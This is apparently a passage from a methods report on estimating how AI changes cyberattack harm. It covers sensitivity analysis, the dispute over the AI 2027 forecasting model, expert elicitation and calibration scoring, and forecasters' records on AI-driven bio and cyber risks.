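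Landolt and colleagues add the AI developer as a third player, who decides when each side gets a new model. A release raises five rates together, including those for finding flaws, building exploits and testing patches. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare barely changed. Giving the defender Mythos Preview while the attacker stayed one model behind cut the frequency to 0.26 and raised the defender's welfare by more than a quarter. The results differ partly because users install patches at the same pace in every case, taking about nine weeks to reach full coverage.

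The rates are judgments by five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues tested the effect of errors in these rates with a Monte Carlo simulation, and giving defenders early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of draws. But they drew every rate independently, although errors in judging one model are likely to affect all its rates. If the panel overrated the new model on every rate, early access is worth less than it appears in the game. If it overrated the old and new models equally, the gap between them, and so the case for early access, may hardly change.

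## Finding which assumptions drive the answer

So far, every factor in the five-factor example has had the same half-to-twice range, so all five have contributed equally to the uncertainty. In practice, attack volume is probably the hardest to estimate, since counts of attempts include automated scans and miss unlogged attempts. Suppose the analyst widens the 90% interval for attack volume to between a quarter of the best guess and four times it (0.5 to 8), and still treats the factors as independent. The median result is still 1.44, but the 90% interval for the result widens to 0.20 to 10, and the chance that harm has fallen rises from 35% to 38%.

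Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes, or how much of its uncertainty remains, when an input or assumption changes. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from uncertainty analysis, which measures only how uncertain the result is. A Monte Carlo simulation shows that the result could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.20 to 10, but finding which factor is responsible for that range requires sensitivity analysis.

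### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method varies one factor at a time from the low end of its range to the high end, keeping the others at their best guesses. Varying attack volume moves the result from 0.36 to 5.8, while varying any other factor moves it only from 0.72 to 2.9. The calculation is easy to follow, and it ranks the factors correctly here because taking logarithms turns the model into a sum, so the effect of each factor doesn't depend on the values of the others.

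Testing one change at a time fails when the effect of one input depends on another. In an earlier example, an intruder had a 20% chance of getting into a company by one route and a 10% chance by another, and took the better one. Suppose securing a route cuts the intruder's chance there to 1%. Securing only the first route lowers the intruder's success rate to 10%, securing only the second changes nothing, and securing both lowers it to 1%. An analyst who tested one change at a time would wrongly conclude that the second route doesn't matter.

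*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* gives a geometric proof of the same weakness. Each combination of three inputs can be plotted as a point in a cube, with the best guesses at the center. Changing one input at a time never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. All the tested points lie within a sphere that touches the cube's faces and fills about half of it. With five inputs, the sphere fills 16% of the equivalent space, and with ten, according to Saltelli and colleagues, only 0.25%. These percentages exaggerate the problem for a model as simple as the five-factor example, but few models are that simple. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 papers, most of them highly cited, and could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than one in ten, yet about a third of the papers changed one input at a time. They suggest that one reason is that varying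 all the inputs together can give a wider range of results than whoever commissioned the model wants.

A forecast's uncertainty range can come from testing very few of its assumptions. In 2020, British modelers estimated that the United Kingdom would have 510,000 COVID-19 deaths if it took no measures, with a range of 410,000 to 550,000. Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* that this range came from varying a single parameter.

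### Break-even analysis

An analyst can also ask what would have to be true for the conclusion to change. In the five-factor example, the attackers' factors multiply to 3.0 and the defenders' to 2.08. AI therefore favors offense unless better detection and patching together divide harm by at least 3.0. A reader who knows something about security teams can judge whether that is believable without accepting the analyst's distributions, so the method is especially useful when people disagree about the probabilities. With the half-to-twice ranges for detection and patching, their product has a 27% chance of reaching 3.0.

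Break-even values for single factors can make a conclusion look more robust than it is. For one factor alone to change the conclusion, the error would have to be sizable, with attack volume at 1.39 instead of 2, or damage per attack 31% lower than assumed. But harm also falls if the analyst has overestimated each of the three attacker factors by 8% and underestimated each of the two defender factors by 8%. Errors that small would be unsurprising, and optimism about attackers' tools could easily lead the analyst to make all five, each of which raises the estimate of harm.

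### Shares of the variance

Sobol indices divide the variance of the result among the inputs while all of them vary. For a result *Y* and an input *Xᵢ*, the first-order index is

*Sᵢ* = Var(E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*]) ÷ Var(*Y*).

The analyst fixes *Xᵢ* at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, repeats this for every value of *Xᵢ*, and measures how much the average varies. *Is it possible to improve existing sample-based algorithm* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2017) explains the index as the average fraction by which the variance would fall if the analyst could fix *Xᵢ*.

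The variance of the logarithm of the five-factor result can be calculated without simulation. Attack volume contributes 0.710 and each other factor 0.178, for a total of 1.42, so volume accounts for 50% of the variance and each other factor for 12.5%. Learning the true volume would narrow the 90% interval from a factor of 7.1 on either side of the median to a factor of 4, while learning any other single factor would narrow it only to 6.3.

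The shares change if the analyst uses the result itself instead of its logarithm. Volume's first-order index falls to 33% and each other factor's to 6%, which adds up to only 58%. The remaining 42% comes from interactions, since a surprisingly high volume does more harm when the success rate is also surprisingly high. Five inputs have 26 possible interactions, so analysts usually report one more number per input, the total index:

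*Tᵢ* = E[Var(*Y* | all inputs except *Xᵢ*)] ÷ Var(*Y*).

An input's total index includes every interaction involving that input. Here it is 67% for volume and 21% for each other factor. A large gap between an input's first-order and total indices is a sign that one-at-a-time results are unreliable. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction is counted once for every input involved.

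Both versions are correct. An insurer interested in average losses needs the shares for the result itself, which depend heavily on rare, very harmful outcomes. Someone asking whether harm has risen or fallen will learn more from the shares for the logarithm of the result.

### Delta and Shapley effects

Variance is a poor summary of a lopsided distribution. Borgonovo's delta therefore compares whole distributions, as *Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (2019) explains. If *f*(*y*) is the distribution of the result and *f*(*y* | *Xᵢ*) the distribution once *Xᵢ* is known, then

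*δᵢ* = ½ E[∫ |*f*(*y*) − *f*(*y* | *Xᵢ*)| d*y*].

The integral is the area between the two curves, averaged over the possible values of the input. Delta is 0 if learning the input would never change the distribution, and it cannot exceed 1. In the five-factor example it is 0.31 for volume and 0.12 for each other factor, whether or not the analyst takes logarithms. Delta can rank inputs differently from Sobol indices. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) applied several methods to one physical model and found that the second most important input depended on the method. Delta's weakness is that its values don't sum to a fixed total, so 0.31 is not a share of the uncertainty.

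When inputs are correlated, their first-order indices can add up to more than 100%. Suppose attack volume and success have a correlation of 0.5. On the log scale, the first-order index is now 62.5% for volume, 40% for success and 10% for each of the other three factors. The total is 132.5% because an analyst who learns the value of either correlated factor also learns something about the other.

Shapley effects, which come from game theory, restore the total to 100%. They credit each input with the variance removed by learning its value. That amount depends on the order in which the inputs are learned, so the method averages over every possible order. If the analyst learns volume first, it removes 62.5% of the variance and success then removes a further 7.5%. In the reverse order, success removes 40% and volume 30%. Averaging gives volume 46% and success 24%. Iooss (2017), in *Shapley effects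 for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, describes the method as dividing among inputs what they contribute jointly through correlation or interaction.

| Measure, with independent factors | Attack volume | Each other factor |
|---|---|---|
| Result when only this factor moves | 0.36 to 5.8 | 0.72 to 2.9 |
| First-order Sobol index, logarithm | 50% | 12.5% |
| First-order Sobol index, result itself | 33% | 6% |
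| Total Sobol index, result itself | 67% | 21% |
| Borgonovo's delta | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Shapley effect, result itself | 48.5% | 12.9% |

Shapley effects are the easiest to report, but they split credit equally among inputs that act or vary together. That split is a convention and doesn't identify causes. An input with no effect of its own, such as the number of news stories about AI hacking, would receive some credit if it rose and fell with attack volume. The research organization SaferAI has applied both delta and Shapley effects to its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

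### Which measurement could change a decision

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. An input can account for half the uncertainty in an answer and still not be worth measuring if learning its value wouldn't improve the decision.

The hospital group in the earlier example would lose $1 million a year to cyberattacks without AI and could buy a safeguard that prevents 10% of its losses. With the wider range for attack volume, the mean of the five-factor result is 2.93, so the safeguard should save $293,000 a year on average. If it costs $250,000, the group should buy it. But a group that could first learn the true attack volume would buy the safeguard only if attempts had risen by a factor of more than about 2.4. Avoiding the purchase in the other cases is worth about $69,000 a year on average. Learning the success factor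 instead is worth about $27,000 a year. A real study of either factor would be worth less, because it would leave some doubt.

If the safeguard costs only $10,000, learning the attack volume is worth less than a dollar a year, because the group would change its mind only if attempts had fallen by more than 90%. Volume still accounts for 50% of the variance of the logarithm.

Suppose the group will buy one of two safeguards that cost the same. One reliably prevents 10% of losses. The other prevents either 4% or 20%, with equal probability, so it is the better choice on average, at 12%. If a trial showed that the true figure was 4%, the group could switch to the first safeguard and save an extra 6% of $2.93 million, or $176,000. There is a one-in-two chance of this, so the trial is worth up to $88,000 a year. Learning the attack volume is worth nothing here, because a higher or lower volume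 changes the savings from both safeguards in proportion and leaves the choice the same.

Saltelli and colleagues list "factor prioritisation" among the usual aims of sensitivity analysis. It means finding the inputs that contribute most to the uncertainty so that researchers can study them further. This is sensible for researchers who don't know what decisions their work will inform, but someone with a particular decision to make should first calculate the value of information, even if only roughly.

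### Changing the model itself

All of these methods keep the equation fixed, whereas structural sensitivity analysis changes the equation or what it is supposed to represent. Each row below changes one assumption in the five-factor example and leaves the other best guesses unchanged.

| Assumption changed | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2 × 1.5 × 1.0) ÷ (1.6 × 1.3) | 1.44 |
| Measure: count break-ins instead of harm, so catching intruders sooner no longer helps | (2 × 1.5) ÷ 1.3 | 2.31 |
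| Baseline: attempts would have grown by half without AI | (1.33 × 1.5 × 1.0) ÷ (1.6 × 1.3) | 0.96 |
| Form: detection and patching stop the same attacks, so only the larger effect counts | (2 × 1.5 × 1.0) ÷ 1.6 | 1.88 |
| Scenario: attackers get a new model half a year before defenders | Average of 3.0 and 1.44 | 2.22 |

Changing the baseline changes the result by a factor of only 1.5, much less than varying the attack volume does, but it reverses the conclusion. An analyst could easily use the wrong baseline by taking the doubling in attempts from a comparison with the last year before AI.

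Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues recommend varying equations and boundary conditions together with the inputs. When three of them did this for forecasts of how much land farmers will irrigate, the estimates varied more than fivefold. In a simulation, the analyst can pick one of several equations at random for each draw and then calculate a Sobol index for the choice of equation. This requires a probability for each equation, and under deep uncertainty the parties may not agree on those probabilities. The analyst can avoid this problem by reporting each equation's result separately. An easier structural test is to leave out part of the data, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it recalculated a trend with individual AI models left out.

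### The dispute over the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, came with statistical models of when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One model extrapolated the growth of AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, here 80%. The forecasters gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon is 10% easier than the one before.

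In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique. One objection concerned the shape of this curve. If the first doubling takes *t* months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

*t* + 0.9*t* + 0.81*t* + … = *t* ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10*t*.

If the first doubling of AI's time horizon takes five months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. That date is the same whether today's AI can handle tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. With ordinary exponential growth, a 15-minute horizon that doubles every five months reaches only 256 hours after 50 months, and starting at 15 nanoseconds would delay every milestone by about 15 years. The choice of curve therefore determines both the forecast and which inputs affect it.

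*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues against lowering the starting horizon on its own. If doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI would also need longer for its next doubling, and the whole curve would shift to a later date. This is a fair objection to changing one input at a time, since titotal's test combined values that the theory rules out.

It doesn't justify the curve, though. The forecasters defend the curve by arguing that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. This gives some support to a curve of that kind, but little reason to pick a particular start date for the acceleration or to think 10% is the right figure. The forecasters describe themselves as highly uncertain about both, and agree with titotal that many different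 curves fit the past data.

A programming error allows a cleaner comparison between the effects of the model's form and its inputs. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.1 and that a superhuman coder would speed it up by a factor of 8.5. To estimate the speedup between those points, the code used a rule that gave 3.06 at the halfway point, but the forecasters had intended a rule that gives 1.87. Correcting the rule made the median date nine months later without changing either estimate. By contrast, the forecasters expected that allowing for uncertainty in the starting horizon would make little difference. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal, another critic and the forecasters' own checks moved this model's median from August 2027 to November 2029.

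Running the model backward exposed the error, because the original rule implied that AI had slowed research in earlier years. The forecasters had not tried this before publication. Running a model backward is a useful check on its form, and none of the indices can replace it.

Parameter estimates can matter at least as much as a model's form. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier model of AI progress that the forecasters cite, correcting some key parameter estimates moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

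### Auditing the framing

Some assumptions enter before anyone writes an equation. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, proposed "sensitivity auditing" to find them. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, present it as a checklist of seven rules:

1. Check whether the mathematics is there mainly to impress.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including those the modelers have forgotten making.
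3. Look for uncertainty that someone has understated or exaggerated.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.
5. Make the model open to inspection.
6. Ask whether it calculates the right thing, and who loses if it doesn't.
7. Carry out a thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analysis.

The third rule covers two abuses. An analyst can narrow the input ranges to get a decisive result, or widen them until nothing seems to follow in order to defeat a proposed regulation. The sixth rule would catch an offense-defense model that shows falling total losses while small firms' losses rise.

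A Dutch government institute estimated that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukemia a year in the Netherlands, which has about 110 cases a year. Reviewers listed 35 assumptions behind this figure, and a workshop that included the institute's own experts ranked them by likely influence on the result. The top-ranked assumption was that power lines cause leukemia at all, which the ministry had asked the institute to assume. The assumptions that the workshop considered most problematic were in numbers the institute had taken from other disciplines, rather than in its own calculations.

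The procedure has no pass mark, so a determined opponent can use it to find fault with any model. It is most useful when the auditors also say how much each assumption could change the result. In the Dutch case, for example, the estimate falls to zero if power lines don't cause leukemia.

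## Eliciting estimates from experts

The analyst in the five-factor example guessed every range. A real study would use records where they exist, but several of the factors have none. Nobody logs the attacks that criminals considered and gave up, and a model released last month has no history of misuse to count. Analysts can fill such gaps with expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgments, with ranges, from specialists. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, note that analysts need experts where other data are missing, which is also where the experts' accuracy is hardest to check.

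Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, warns against treating elicitation as a low-cost alternative to research. He would use it only when even the best available research doesn't provide enough knowledge for a timely decision. This is often the case in arguments about AI and security, because an AI model can become outdated before a careful study of it is finished.

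### Why simply asking doesn't work

Words such as "likely" are too vague to put into a model. In a set of slides, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan reports that when members of the executive committee of the EPA's Science Advisory Board put numbers on such words, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude.

Asking for numbers removes the ambiguity but not the biases. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so a specialist who has just read about an AI-run break-in will probably overestimate how often such break-ins happen. People also start from the first number they think of and adjust it too little. Both habits make intervals too narrow, even among physicists. For more than two decades, the error ranges on the recommended value for the speed of light did not include today's best value.

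An interviewer can reduce the problem by asking for the extremes first and the best estimate last. In Morgan's example, a colleague says the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes at most. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive and a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

In the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, each expert answers a questionnaire alone. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, the experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015) lists weaker social pressure as a major strength of the method over other group methods. But the answers can also settle because experts move toward the middle of the group without learning anything.

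The IDEA protocol keeps the private estimates and adds a real discussion. Its name stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe the steps:

1. Each expert investigates the questions and gives a private first estimate.
2. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates, and the experts discuss what the questions mean and what the evidence is. They don't have to agree.
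3. Each expert gives a second private estimate, which is final.
4. The analyst combines the final estimates mathematically.

For a quantity, each expert states the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two bounds. For the probability of a single event, they leave out the confidence rating, because few people can say how confident they are in a probability. Hemming and colleagues also advise holding back background data until the discussion, so that nobody anchors on it.

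When experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to rescale their answers before comparing them. Suppose an expert estimates that AI multiplies attack volume by 2, with bounds of 1 and 4 at 70% confidence. Stretching each side proportionally to get a 90% interval gives 0.7 to 4.6, while fitting a lognormal distribution gives 0.7 to 6.0, so the upper bound depends on a choice the expert didn't make. The basic protocol also doesn't specify whether a best guess is a mean, a median or a most likely value. That choice made a large difference in the earlier example, which multiplied four lopsided factors.

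SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also begins with private judgments but ends with a single distribution that the group agrees on. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so experts can accept the result without giving up their own views. An analyst can put this distribution straight into a model, but a forceful expert or facilitator can shape it, and the distribution itself doesn't show how far apart the experts were.

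There is little evidence for choosing between such procedures. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found that pooled judgments almost always outperformed individual ones, and that the discussion round improved both. But *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports that recommendations on almost every choice of method lack empirical evidence.

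### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst tests the experts by asking them calibration questions from their own field alongside the questions of interest. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis.

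Suppose an expert gives 20 intervals, each at 90%, and 14 of them contain the truth. A calibrated expert would average 18. If the questions are independent, the probability that a calibrated expert gets 14 or fewer is

Σₖ₌₀¹⁴ C(20, *k*) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.011,

or about 1%. Either the expert was very unlucky or the intervals are too narrow. The number of questions matters a great deal here. With 10 questions, a calibrated expert would get 7 or fewer about 7% of the time, so the same hit rate is much weaker evidence.

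Cooke's calibration score extends this test. Experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which divide the possible values into four bins with probabilities *pᵢ* of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If *sᵢ* is the share of true answers that fall into each bin, the mismatch is

Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* ÷ *pᵢ*),

and the score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large. An expert can therefore score badly even when the intervals contain the truth as often as they should. Suppose 18 of 20 true answers fall inside the intervals, with one miss on each side, but 15 of the 18 lie above the median. The score is only about 0.03, because this expert consistently guesses too low.

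Scoring calibration alone would reward experts for giving very wide intervals, so Cooke's second score measures informativeness. It compares the expert's distribution with one that spreads probability evenly over the plausible range. On a scale of 0 to 100, an expert with a median of 50 and an interval of 40 to 60 scores 1.15, while one with the same median and an interval of 25 to 75 scores 0.37.

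The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration and informativeness scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a threshold. In practice, the weight depends mostly on calibration. An expert with a calibration score of 0.5 and an informativeness score of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.2. Without a threshold, a more confident expert with scores of 0.001 and 1.2 would get 0.0012, less than 1% of the two experts' combined weight.

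Large gaps in calibration between experts are normal. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, on subjects from ice sheets to invasive carp. The best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. According to Colson and Cooke's 2018 article, fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate.

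### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose one expert's 90% interval for a factor is 1 to 2, and another's is 4 to 8. Averaging the endpoints gives a compromise interval of 2.5 to 5, but neither expert thinks the factor is likely to fall in it. If both have lognormal distributions, the first expert gives that interval a probability of 0.3% and the second gives it 28%.

Mixing the distributions means drawing from the first expert's distribution half the time and from the second's the other half. The 90% interval is then about 1.1 to 7.4, with one peak near 1.4, another near 5.5 and very little probability between 2 and 4. The range from 2.5 to 5, which was the 90% interval when we averaged the ends of the two experts' intervals, has a probability of only 14% in the mixture.

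Some statisticians have defended averaging the ends of experts' ranges, and it can work well when the experts share the same evidence and differ only by small random errors. But in 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the averaged distributions were so overconfident or biased that a standard test rejected them at the 5% level. The same test rejected the best single expert's distributions in only 7 studies.

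Experts disagree widely on questions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half from disagreement among them. A range that reflects only the typical expert's own uncertainty therefore leaves out about half the variation.

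Morgan would usually not combine experts' judgments. If experts hold different theories of how something works, the combined distribution may represent nobody's view, so he prefers to show their judgments side by side. He is firmest about this when the judgments will go into a nonlinear model, which includes any model that multiplies its inputs. Suppose one expert thinks AI multiplies both attempts and their success rate by 1.2, for a total of 1.44, while another thinks it multiplies them by 4 and 3, for a total of 12. If an analyst mixes the experts' estimates for each factor separately and draws from each mixture at random, half the draws will pair one expert's estimate of attempts with the other's estimate of success, giving 3.6 or 4.8. The analyst can avoid this by running the model once for each expert and then comparing or mixing the results.

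### Does weighting by performance help?

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in the 33 studies. When they set and judged the weights on the same questions, performance weights did better in 32 studies. In a fairer test, they set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions and judged them on the rest. Performance weights then had the better combined score in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. The typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 in the first test to 1.4 in the second.

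The advantage of performance weighting came entirely from narrower distributions. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small, since calibration scores often differ by several orders of magnitude within one panel. It still matters to someone deciding whether AI has raised harm at all, because a falsely narrow interval is worse for that decision than a wide one.

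Earlier tests gave mixed results. The decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke objects that testing performance weighting by removing one question at a time is biased against it, and gives the example of a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance, the other 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the combined forecast for tails drops to 32%, and the toss being predicted is the tail that was removed. Over ten tosses, this bias makes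 the combined forecast look about a hundred times worse than it is. The objection is sound, and a later analysis that tried every way of splitting the questions favored performance weighting in 45 of 62 studies.

Other critics doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough to base weights on it. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2015) replied that such critics had ignored the public data on how experts perform. The data do support weighting on average, but in about a third of the 33 studies the method gave all the weight to a single expert, usually based on about ten questions. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane) acknowledges that the method also takes a lot of work.

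For AI and security, finding good calibration questions is harder than calculating the scores. An analyst could ask experts how many flaws the US government will add to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities next month. An expert who answers such questions well may still know little about how many break-ins would have happened without AI, and no calibration question can test that knowledge directly.

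### How forecasters have done on AI risks

Morgan's most basic caution is that people who know a subject well can't always predict it. He expects predictive skill to be rarer the more an outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. Harm from cyberattacks depends heavily on the choices of criminals and defenders, so experts' forecasting records matter more than their credentials.

The best-documented estimates come from biology. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (FRI, 2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Both groups then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a given capability, and for others that added safeguards.

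The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. It fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

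Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. This serious error about timing doesn't show that the 1.5% was wrong, since that figure was an estimate of the risk once AI had the capability.

A later FRI survey gives some reason to doubt the 1.5%. After o3 had passed the test, a new panel of 77 forecasters gave a median of 0.3% for a very similar disaster in 2028, the same as the earlier baseline. The comparison is rough, because different people answered and the question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Still, if the conditional forecasts were a good guide to how such forecasters would react to an AI passing the test, the new median should have been closer to 1.5%.

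Cyber forecasts have a shorter record. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked whether such an attack would hit critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. Even a two-hour outage could count as disruption, but there also had to be credible reporting that the attackers used AI and worked for a state. The 67 forecasters' final estimate was 4%, and no such event occurred.

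The group's final forecast of 4% was on the right side, but it is weak evidence of their skill. Its Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), is 0.04² = 0.0016, close to the perfect score of 0. Even if the true chance had been 20%, though, the event would have failed to happen four times out of five. A final forecast is also easier to make than one from the previous December, because little time remains for the event to occur.

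In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts:

| Year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Forecast losses for 2031 are 52% higher in the rapid scenario than in the other, and the experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses in the rapid scenario would reach $93 billion or more. Criminals use AI in both scenarios, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of AI compared with no AI. The forecasts also look low compared with recent growth. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the same growth rate would take them to about $87 billion in 2031, well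 above the median forecast even for rapid progress. The experts may have good reasons to expect growth to slow, but anyone who cites these forecasts as evidence of an AI-driven surge should know that they imply a slowdown.

Checking them will be difficult. The scenarios describe how far AI has progressed by 2030, so nobody will know which scenario applies when the FBI publishes its figure for 2026. Whether a forecast comes true can also depend on its exact wording. The same experts gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

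The clearest test so far compared forecasts with the results of a randomized trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict how many of 153 novices would complete three core laboratory tasks in eight weeks. All the novices could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use AI models from mid-2025.

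| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, and the virologists were furthest away. But the virologists were closer than the superforecasters on relative uplift. Their median estimates imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that it would double, and the trial detected no benefit. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy comparison. About five novices succeeded in one group and four in the other.

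Together with the virology test, this result is a reason not to correct all forecasts in the same direction. Forecasters expected AI to take much longer to pass a difficult test than it did, and to help people in a laboratory far more than it did. An analyst who raises every estimate because experts underestimated AI on tests could make the estimates of practical uplift less accurate.

After the trial, 65 forecasters estimated the risk of a major outbreak again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together after they had seen the result and one another's forecasts. We can't tell from the survey whether this happened because they learned something or because they conformed to the group, which is a long-standing problem with the Delphi method.

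### AI models as substitute experts

Human experts are slow, expensive and scarce, particularly those who know both AI and computer security. Some researchers therefore use AI models to simulate experts. Landolt and colleagues simulated five, and Murray and colleagues use simulated experts alongside a human panel in their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

The best general test is to ask AI models and people about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, then wait for the outcomes. FRI does this with ForecastBench, and in October 2025 it reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). AI models have improved a lot since then, so these scores don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 compare with superforecasters.

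In February 2026, FRI published the superforecasters' own predictions of when AI would overtake them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the blog post summarizing the survey differed greatly from the full report. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for combining superforecasters with AI rather than choosing between them. The company has a financial interest in that conclusion, but it could still be right if people and AI models make different mistakes.

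Doing well on forecasting questions is only partial evidence that a language model can replace a security expert. Many forecasting questions have a long history of similar events, whereas the factors in a model of AI-assisted attacks often have none. A language model tested on past events may also have seen the answers in training. An analyst who wants to use Cooke's scores on a simulated expert therefore needs calibration questions whose answers appeared only after the language model's training data ended.

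Simulated panels also make it easy to overstate how many opinions an estimate rests on. If *n* experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent experts. For five people with a correlation of 0.3, this is about 2.3. Five copies of one AI model with different invented biographies might have a correlation of 0.8, which makes them worth about 1.2 independent experts, and a thousand copies would be worth only 1.25. Their close agreement would produce a narrow range, but mostly because they share the same training.

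## Measured uplift: trials with people and trends in AI cyber capability

Researchers can measure some of the quantities that forecasters have to guess. Randomized trials directly measure uplift, which is how much AI adds to what people can already do, by giving AI to a randomly chosen half of the participants and comparing the two halves. These trials take months, so most of the evidence on AI and hacking comes from tests of AI models working alone. Such tests can keep up with new models, but they don't measure how much a model would help a particular attacker.

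### RAND's trial of AI and novice hackers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The 157 participants attempted hacking challenges that made up three simulated end-to-end attacks. Half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

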